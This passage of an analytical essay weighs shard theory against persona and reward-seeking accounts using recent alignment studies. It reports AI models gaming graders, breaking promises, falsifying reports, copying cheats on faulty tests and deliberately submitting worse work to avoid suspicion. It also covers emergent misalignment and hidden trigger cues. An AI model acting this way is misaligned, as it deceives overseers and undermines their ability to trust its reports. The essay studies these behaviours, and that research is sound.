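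The comparison fails for language models, as Turner later conceded, because they are trained on text about exams, unit tests and reinforcement learning before they receive their first reward. How often a thought about the tests occurs at the start strongly affects how fast training reinforces it. Under a policy gradient, the average update to a thought with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p). A thought that occurs in one episode in 100 will therefore at first grow about 100 times as fast as an equally useful one that occurs in one episode in 10,000.

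Turner gave two more reasons for considering reward optimisers more likely than he had in 2022. Pretraining text contains the stereotype of a clever AI that always pursues reward, and a model that regards itself as a clever AI may behave that way. Giving language models particular priorities had also proved easier than he expected, so he thought someone could easily build a reward optimiser on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to be one.

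Turner still predicted that reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a model that pursues reward itself. His main evidence was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the reward function was plainly broken.

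Even a rate many times higher would fit Turner's prediction. But the experiment tests only tampering, and an agent could act entirely for the sake of reward without tampering with the mechanism that assigns it. Turner acknowledged that nobody had experimental data on that possibility.

### What would prove the prediction wrong

In the follow-up essay, Turner published criteria for deciding whether he was wrong. The first prediction fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication describes a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

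1. When it has a clear choice between more reward without the task done and the task done without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
2. The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

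The second prediction, about the cause, fails only if the first one does and there is evidence that the model wasn't just acting out stories about AI. Turner would accept any one of three kinds of evidence: the same behaviour in a model that had never read about AI, behaviour that persisted after the stereotype of the badly behaved AI was removed, or a credible analysis that traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

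These criteria are stricter than Turner's definition. A model that chose reward over the task 95% of the time, but never tried to influence the reward signal, would be a reward optimiser by his definition but would fail the third condition. The requirement of diverse tasks also matters for shard theory. A model that pursued reward only when writing code would fail the first condition, but its pursuit of reward would be a good example of a contextual influence.

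Some readers doubted that the distinction matters much in practice. One asked how their plans should differ for a true reward optimiser and a model that merely games its tasks, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to seize. Another answered that developers would need to work much harder to protect the reward function from a true reward optimiser, and added that systems that keep learning after release may well have a reward signal.

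### Gwern's objection

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that Turner's thesis fails even for the methods it covers. A model-free method can train a network that contains its own learning algorithm, and that inner algorithm can pursue reward even though the outer method only adjusts weights.

Gwern's example is a slot machine with two arms, of which the left pays better. A simple network with no inputs, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left arm. If the arms are then swapped, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its weights. A second network has a memory, sees the rewards it has received, and is trained while the arms swap from time to time. It learns to change arms after several failures, and still does so when its weights are frozen.

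The network has learned something close to Bayesian inference. Suppose the good arm pays out 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have just swapped. A pull is four times as likely to pay nothing if the arms have swapped, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. Those odds are 256 to 999 after four failures in a row and 1,024 to 999 after five, so the network should change arms after the fifth.

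Gwern is right that we can't infer what a trained network pursues from the fact that its training method contains no goal. The slot machine example is weaker evidence that the network values reward. Gwern points out that the network could be replaced by a one-line rule that keeps pulling the same arm as long as recent rewards add up to enough. Such a rule responds to reward as a cue, just as the baby grabs when it sees juice. The example also includes no task apart from getting the reward, so we can't use it to tell which of the two the network would choose.

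The example suggests what to expect from language models, which routinely change their approach after reading that a test has failed. If developers train a model under many graders that use different criteria, it will get more reward by working out which criteria the current grader uses. Further training could strengthen this habit.

### Teaching a model false beliefs about its grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported a way to measure this habit (Højmark, Scheurer et al., *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Normally the grader rewards what the developers want, so a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model act alike. To tell them apart, the researchers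 gave models false beliefs about the grader.

The researchers used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, from a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher marks to list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. The researchers trained one copy of a model to predict these documents and another copy to predict documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described which style the grader rewarded and which users preferred, but not how AI models responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks.

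If f is a feature such as using comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader likes f, users dislike f) − R(grader dislikes f, users like f)

where R is the share of answers that have the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, Højmark and colleagues mostly report the difference in log-odds:

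Δ = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

In the example, Δ is about 1.7.

The documents had to give two parties opposing preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models assumed that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and started to write comprehensions.

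The researchers also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which would have taken far fewer resources. The results were unstable, probably because models often identified the prompt as a possible test. GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons when the preferences were in the user's message. When the researchers added a one-line prefix hinting at a hidden purpose, it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

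### A rising gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers tested three neutral choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Combining the three style choices with six pairs of parties and two directions gave 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint. The researchers ran these models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

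On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first checkpoint and the last, whichever party opposed the grader. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 in all three comparisons. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to any authority they read about.

The increase was clear on short Python problems, but on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.17. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A shard theorist would expect this pattern if training on code had built the influence. The pattern isn't clear evidence for shard theory, though, because the models may also have recalled the documents less often in some tasks.

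*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers on OpenAI's alignment blog, includes an example that needed no false documents. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The researchers picked out this single transcript. Across their tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts.

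### Honesty as the grader's preference

Whether a model writes loops hardly matters, so the researchers ran the experiment again with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The model then faced a programming task that it could finish only with a certain tool, after promising a supervisor that it would never use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

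| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap rises from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. It also grows from small to large in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Documents in which the grader wanted the task finished hardly changed its behaviour, but those in which the grader wanted honesty cut the lying to 9%. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the lying, probably because both made honesty more prominent. A developer who saw only the 9% result could easily mistake the late checkpoint for an honest model.

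### Does the measure track reward-seeking?

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model had, so the measure at least moved in the right direction.

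A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. The documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a tendency to satisfy graders that extends beyond those cheats.

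The gap may have grown simply because later o3 checkpoints recall the documents better. They did mention the documents more often in their reasoning, even when they reasoned for the same length of time. When the researchers looked only at answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of ten task sets, so it isn't a strong check. A better argument against this explanation is that improved recall should also have widened the gaps between the other parties.

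The idea of a grader may also be more closely connected with programming than the ideas of users or executives are. The researchers suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, but they hadn't done so. The evidence for an increase also comes from a single training run, and each fine-tuned model was trained only once. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more responsive to its grader, but we can't tell from them how common the effect is.

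### Signs of the grader inside other models

Anthropic has searched its models' activations for thoughts about graders. Højmark and colleagues report two of its findings from 2026 system cards, the documents that laboratories publish about new models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training.

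Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 distinguishes passive awareness of grading from attempts to exploit the grader. Usually the model just seemed to believe that someone would grade its work, but sometimes it appeared to act to satisfy the grader. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that summarised the card, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk, and 6% showed active exploitation.

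As Højmark and colleagues note, these experiments measure awareness, not reward-seeking. A model can know that it is being graded without being motivated by the grade. Anthropic's steering experiment comes closer to testing motivation. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded, it earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits that graders encouraged. But these habits were mainly stylistic, and suppressing the representation didn't cause egregious misbehavior. This is evidence that the representation has a modest influence on what the model does.

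The same representations were less active in deployment than in the training environments, as shard theory would predict if training had built an influence tied to being graded. However, making the training environments look more like deployment changed some of the same habits while reducing awareness only modestly, so other features of the environments must also affect those habits.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more troubling case. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Turner's third condition covers this kind of attempt to deceive the process that assigns the score. But it was one incident, and a model that cared only about appearing to complete its task would have had the same reason to do it.

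### How much of the prediction survives

No published result yet meets all three of Turner's conditions. The contrastive study bears on them as follows:

| Turner's condition | Evidence from the contrastive study |
|---|---|
| Chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks | Suggestive results on a narrow range of tasks |
| Comes from standard reinforcement learning | Largely met |
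| Tries to influence the reward signal itself | Not tested by the contrastive method |

The 87% figure seems to pass the 70% threshold, but it doesn't measure the choice Turner describes. When the grader rewards finishing the task, the model can get both the reward and the finished task by giving up only honesty. The reverse case is closer to Turner's choice. When the grader rewarded honesty and finishing the task earned nothing, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time. Honesty alone can't explain this, since the same checkpoint lied freely when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Nor can obedience to OpenAI's leadership, which wanted the task finished in this version. In this setting, the model evidently gave more weight to what was rewarded than to the task. But the experiment covered only two settings, both about honesty under pressure. In the tests of coding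 style, the model could finish the task whichever party it followed.

The second condition is largely met because the o3 run was ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities. The documents used in the later fine-tuning described graders' preferences, but didn't tell the model to maximise reward or show it examples of doing so. One could still object that training on thousands of such documents will lead any model to reason about the grader.

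The contrastive method also can't distinguish a model that values approval itself from one that seeks it for another reason, such as avoiding retraining, because both would follow the grader equally faithfully. Similarly, a model could meet all three of Turner's criteria while wanting reward only as a means. Such a model would prove his published forecast wrong, but it wouldn't refute his 2022 claim about what agents value intrinsically. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward in the current episode, and argues that similar motives are at least comparably plausible. For instance, a model might want to be the version that its developers keep. It will act like a reward-seeker as long as scores decide which version that is.

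Turner's prediction about reward optimisers therefore stands. Shard theory also predicts more broadly that learned influences will concern the task and not the accompanying reward, and this prediction looks much weaker for language models. The late o3 checkpoint often acted on its beliefs about what the grader would reward, and this tendency grew with training. Turner's revised argument can explain this, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because training can now strengthen concern with the task, concern with the grader, or both. A shard theorist can still predict that concern with the grader will be one influence among several and will be strongest in situations that resemble graded training.

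Researchers could test that prediction by teaching models that the grader gives full marks for leaving the task undone, then asking them to fix software, book travel and comfort someone in distress. If a model followed the grader more than 70% of the time in all three settings, and tried to manipulate its score whenever it could, Turner would be wrong and shard theory would have failed an important test. If it followed the grader only when fixing software, shard theory would have passed. To test whether the model valued approval for its own sake, they could teach one copy that developers use the scores to retrain it and another that the scores are deleted unread. A model that wanted approval only as a means to something else would ignore the grader once it believed the scores had no consequences.

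## Whether a learned value stays tied to its training context

Shard theory predicts that a learned influence stays tied to contexts like those in which training built it. According to *Shard Theory*, a reinforced shard is more likely to trigger again when the learner receives "similar cognitive inputs", so its influence should weaken as inputs become less similar. A model that tried to please its grader when it fixed software, but not when it comforted someone, would fit this prediction.

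Shard theory allows a learned value to spread somewhat beyond its training context, but it would count against the theory if narrow training changed a model's behavior about equally in all contexts. In 2025, researchers found what looked very much like such a change.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. An answer counts as misaligned, roughly, if it expresses a wish to harm or control people, or encourages something harmful.

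The effect varied widely between questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had picked for their interesting answers, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Rewording the eight questions to look more like programming tasks raised the rate from 20% to 65%. The misaligned behavior had spread much further than most people expected, but it was still most common in situations like those in which the model had learned it.

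Other teams have since produced the effect in many ways. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and found broad misconduct each time. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. They also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded o3-mini for bad advice. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so broad misconduct must be fairly easy for these models to learn.

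The effect isn't universal, though. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of their 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. These were among the largest, and across all the models the correlation between size and susceptibility was 0.67. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of eight open models and 13 training sets, found no clear relationship with size, so the correlation may depend on which models and data researchers choose.

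Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training and found that the misconduct appeared late. In the runs where it occurred, the last copy saved before it appeared had already learned, on average, 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. They conclude that broad misconduct comes from overtraining and that developers can avoid it by stopping training early.

The delay may partly reflect what tests can detect. Suppose training adds 3 to the log-odds of both insecure code and hostile answers. If the model initially wrote insecure code 10% of the time and gave hostile answers 0.1% of the time, those rates would rise to 69% and 2%. A small test could easily miss hostile answers at a rate of 2%. The narrow habit and the broad one could therefore grow together, even if researchers notice the narrow one much earlier.

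### Learning to cheat in realistic training

Developers wouldn't deliberately train a commercial model on insecure code, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this in a realistic version of Anthropic's reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models that learned to cheat on their tasks also became misaligned more broadly. MacDiarmid's team then gave them ordinary safety training on chat-like requests. Misconduct disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

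The cheating spread beyond the tasks where it had earned reward, which counts against a very narrow version of shard theory. But the effect of the safety training spread less than its designers would have wanted and was strongest in situations like those used in training, as shard theory predicts.

MacDiarmid's team also reduced the broad misconduct by 75–90% by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The persona account offers a natural explanation, since cheating with permission, unlike cheating against instructions, isn't evidence of a dishonest character.

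Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when OpenAI models learned to cheat on real programming tasks. The models became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but didn't give the cartoonishly evil answers, such as praise for a dictator, that training on bad advice had produced. Deception and sabotage are more like cheating than such praise is, so the result fits the view that a learned value spreads less to situations that are less like its training context. A persona theorist could equally say that the models had learned to play a cheat rather than a villain.

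### Similarity in the model's own representation

A person sees nothing in common between a question about boredom and a bug in a program. A shard theorist can reply that a network learns its own features and may represent both similarly, as requests from a user to an assistant.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on six open models and four sets of harmful training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded how each model represented the training prompts and 822 other prompts from real users. They measured the distance from each user prompt to the average training prompt as

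distance = 1 − cos(a, t)

where a is the model's activation for the user prompt and t is its average activation for the training prompts. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. After fine-tuning, another model scored each answer for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less evil answers. Before fine-tuning there was almost no relationship. The correlation somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that worked best, although many other layers gave similar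 results. Predicting the scores on single questions is harder. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict the score on each question afterwards, and explained 20–50% of the variation.

Format mattered as well as content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises whose code returned the same advice. Across all the data they reformatted this way, training on the code format produced about half as much misconduct on ordinary questions as training on the original format. This would be odd if the model were only learning what sort of person gives such advice, since the advice was the same.

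This defence of shard theory is testable only if researchers decide what counts as similar before they see where a lesson has spread. Otherwise, any result would fit the theory. Li and colleagues measured distance before fine-tuning, so their results could have contradicted the prediction. But the prediction is now much less distinctive, because anyone who thinks that networks generalise according to their internal representations would expect the same correlation, whether or not they believe in shards. Roger made the same complaint about the theory as a whole. The prediction is also less useful to developers, who can't foresee how far a lesson will spread by reading the training data.

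A measure of distance could even work because the model represents people. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in its activations were similar across four unrelated subjects, which suggests the model had a general representation of recklessness. When Nadaf blocked this representation throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

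This is good evidence that the broad effect relies on something the model already had. It is weaker evidence that the effect can be separated from what the model was trained to do, because blocking the representation also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice. Nadaf's own comparison of insecure code with the same code requested for teaching is also hard for the persona account to explain. On that account, the teaching request should imply an innocent character, but models trained with it gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, against 1.8–5.2% for models trained without it.

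Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects instead of one, and found more broad misconduct. A persona theorist would expect this, because someone who gives bad advice about everything is more clearly a bad adviser. Cues like those in the juice example would also have much the same effect. Suppose each lesson equally strengthens a cue for its subject and a cue common to all subjects, and training stops once the two together reach a fixed strength. With one subject, each cue supplies half of that strength. With four subjects, the common cue gains four times as much as each subject's cue, so it supplies four-fifths. On a new subject, only the common cue is present, so the habit of giving bad advice is stronger after lessons on four subjects than after lessons on one.

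Researchers disagree about how much the affected models have in common internally. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misconduct to particular attention heads, the components that move information between words, and found that three of the five most important locations recurred in every model it examined. Li and colleagues compared the directions in activation space that accompany misconduct. In Olmo, an open model, the directions were similar after training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice (cosine 0.77), but unrelated after training on bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Both findings could be true, since the same component can carry different information, but the second makes it harder to believe that all harmful training selects the same villainous persona.

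### Misconduct that appears only with certain cues

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only confine it to situations that resemble the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the usual test questions, either plainly or with an instruction to format the answer like code. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time to plain questions and 22.3% of the time to questions with the formatting instruction.

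A subject can act as a cue, just as a format can. In another experiment, one training recipe in five was for fish and contained something poisonous, while the rest were harmless. After training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and never to someone bored on a road trip. The cue limited when the model misbehaved far more than it limited how. Once a cue was present, models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived people on subjects unrelated to their training data.

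These results change how we should read earlier reports that further training cures misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and also got near-perfect results on plain questions, but their model still gave misaligned answers about ten times as often with the code format. That rate was only 0.41%, so the later training had removed most of the misconduct even with the code format.

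Inoculation prompting also leaves behind cues that trigger the trained behavior, and these are hard to guess. In one experiment, the training data included harmless personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler without that prompt, but nearly always did when it was present and the question also used the answer format from training. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A model that had inferred a character from the meaning of its instructions should have done the opposite, so this looks more like a response to familiar words. This isn't a general rule, since the results varied greatly between training runs and a different inoculation prompt left a much narrower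 set of cues.

Mixed data may have this effect because a learner can separate two cues that have always occurred together, like the juice and the kitchen, only when it meets one without the other. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), when every example of an unusual behaviour also contained some incidental feature, models sometimes showed almost none of the behaviour elsewhere. Adding clean examples of the same task, with neither the feature nor the behaviour, made the models show the behaviour when the feature was present and rarely otherwise. For one harmless behaviour, answering as if in the nineteenth century, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that showed it rose from 8.1% to 71.9% when the feature was present.

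Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the strength of the behaviour is the sum of a weight for the task and a weight for the feature. The unusual examples require only that

w(task) + w(feature) = 1

and many pairs of weights satisfy this. They suggest that training prefers solutions that put most of the weight on the task. The clean examples require w(task) = 0, which forces w(feature) to be 1. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation, and a large network is certainly more complicated than a sum of two weights.

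If this account is roughly right, a learned behaviour becomes tied to its context when the training data also include examples of where it doesn't belong. Narrow training alone isn't enough. Betley's team trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, with no examples of when to behave normally, and the misconduct spread widely. In the mixtures, ordinary conversations provided those examples. Real training data are almost always mixed, so we should expect context-bound habits to be common in commercial models, including habits that developers don't think to test for.

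### Cheating after seeing a teammate cheat

Context can also change a model's behavior without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents, whose model weights were fixed, solved programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that passed anyway.

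When agents based on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Approval explains part of the effect. Vaid showed agents identical cheats and changed only the label, and the agents copied cheats labeled as accepted far more often. Cheating among lone agents rose from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68 when a single added sentence told them that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. But 68% of agents still copied the cheat when shown a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to do this. Agents could also see from the record how to pass the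 test, and models readily imitate a method they have just seen.

The habit partly carried over to new problems. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat then tackled a second problem with an empty record, but with the earlier exchange still in the conversation. Of these, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where no cheat in the record was labelled as accepted, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

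We would expect this if the influence depended on what the agent could see. The result also shows how badly a test of a lone agent can underestimate what the same model will do in a group. Vaid didn't examine how the models were trained, so the result doesn't show that training had built a shard for copying accepted work.

### Values shown by default and on request

If values depend on context, we can ask whether a model uses the same machinery when it shows a value unprompted as when someone tells it to hold that value. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, studied this mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 26,334 real user queries and ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence and power. The models answered either with no special instructions or with instructions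 to hold a particular value. For each condition, the researchers computed a value vector:

v = average activation when an answer expressed the value − average activation when it did not

They then removed what the two vectors shared. If the unprompted vector were (3, 4) and the prompted one (5, 0), the shared part would be (3, 0), leaving (0, 4) as the part unique to unprompted expression. They also looked for value neurons, individual units in the network that push its activations along these vectors.

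The mechanisms partly overlapped. The two vectors for a value pointed in broadly similar directions at every layer, and some neurons contributed to both. The vectors from prompted answers changed a model's expressed values more strongly, while those from unprompted answers produced more varied wording. The part unique to prompted values also made models follow instructions more closely in tasks unrelated to values, such as translation. So telling a model to value kindness strengthens whatever kindness it already has and also activates something like obedience. A researcher who changes a prompt and sees different values may be measuring both.

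In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent a value the same way in the abstract and in particular situations. They trained probes on abstract descriptions of ten values, such as curiosity, equality and rest, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The probes also detected the values in the models' reasoning about decisions and in stories that didn't name them. A probe for curiosity, for example, could respond to a story about children deciphering an old diary. The representation of a value therefore isn't confined to one kind of text.

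Next they pushed the models' activations along the direction each probe had learned. This changed which option a model chose in a concrete dilemma and whether it judged that an event involved the value, but not whether it judged that an abstract description was about the value. The researchers conclude that abstract values act as stable anchors. The abstract questions may instead have been so easy that the push couldn't change the answers. The descriptions came from sentences written to be clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, whereas the researchers left out events about which the model was already nearly certain.

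Neither study directly contradicts shard theory, since a learner can have one concept of kindness and still act on it only in certain situations. Pope and Turner expect shards to draw on a shared world model. But *BACH-V* makes it easier to see how a value could spread. If training strengthened the link between a general concept and action, the effect would reach every situation that activates the concept. The experiments don't show when a model activates the concept without intervention, because the researchers added it from outside.

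### Trading honesty against kindness

Someone whose friend has baked an awful cake has to balance honesty against kindness. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured how language models strike this balance, using a model that psychologists had developed for people. It gives each possible remark a total utility:

U = ω(inf) × U(inf) + ω(soc) × U(soc) + ω(pre) × U(pre)

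The terms stand for being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about both. Each ω is a weight, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities. This weighted sum has the same form as the sum of bids from active shards, so the question is whether the weights stay fixed.

A speaker's choice of words depends on how much weight they give to information and to kindness. Suppose "it was bad" scores 1 for information and "it was good" scores 1 for kindness, and leave out any concern for appearances. A speaker who gives information a weight of 2 and kindness a weight of 1 chooses the honest remark 73% of the time. With weights of 1 and 3, they choose it 12% of the time. When people in the original study had to be both informative and kind, they compromised, for example by saying that the cake was "not amazing". The commercial reasoning models favoured information by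 default. When told to make someone feel good, they shifted much further than people did, to a pattern that Murthy and Qian identify with sycophancy.

A change in the weights here doesn't necessarily mean that the model's values changed, because the model was instructed what to aim for. A user who only sounded upset would be a better test. The study's training experiments are more informative about where the weights come from. The researchers combined two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods, and tracked the weights during training. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model had a more lasting effect than the feedback or the method. This fits the idea that fine-tuning adjusts tendencies a model already has, and it suggests that feedback alone would have trouble setting those weights.

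### Comparing the three explanations

Shard theory best explains why misconduct was more common in situations that resembled the training data, and why harmless cues could bring it back. It can also explain why misconduct spread broadly, if the training data lacked contrast and the model represented the situations as similar. It doesn't by itself explain why training on insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis. Cues can help predict where a learned habit will appear, but the model had never praised Nazis in training.

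The persona account explains this, because the kind of person who would secretly sabotage a user's code may well hold other repellent views. It also explains why permission to cheat makes cheating spread less. It has more trouble explaining the effects of format and of cues whose effects contradict their meaning. Li and colleagues found that when they told a model to be evil, its conduct didn't depend on how far the prompt was from any training data, and they take this to refute the persona account. That conclusion is too strong, because an explicit instruction applies to every prompt, whereas fine-tuning might leave unsettled which character the model plays. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas". This would fit nearly all the evidence, but it brings the persona account close to shard theory.

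A single goal explains the pattern least well. If training had replaced a model's goal with a harmful one, the model might hide that goal during tests and act on it elsewhere. But behaving well on road trips and badly on fishing trips would not serve the goal. A goal of winning approval alone would explain why accepted cheats spread, but not why agents copied cheats that an audit had rejected, or why rewarding bad advice about cars would lead a model to recommend robbing a bank.

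An experiment could separate the accounts by varying the implied character and the distance independently. Researchers would reward a model for adding false charges to repair bills. In one version the customer doesn't know, and in the other the customer has asked for false bills to train fraud investigators. Before training, the researchers would use Li's measure to choose new tasks that are equally close to both versions, and others that are equally far from both. All the new tasks would offer a chance to be dishonest, and none would mention fraud training. The accounts predict different results:

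| Account | Where the model should be dishonest afterwards |
|---|---|
| Shard theory | Mainly in the close tasks, after either version |
| Persona account | In close and distant tasks after the secret charges, but rarely after the requested ones |
| Single goal of pleasing the grader | In any task where it believes the grader rewards dishonesty, and nowhere else |

The researchers would have to fix the layer and the measure of distance in advance, and say which characters they expected the model to infer. Otherwise shard theorists and persona theorists could both explain any result afterwards.
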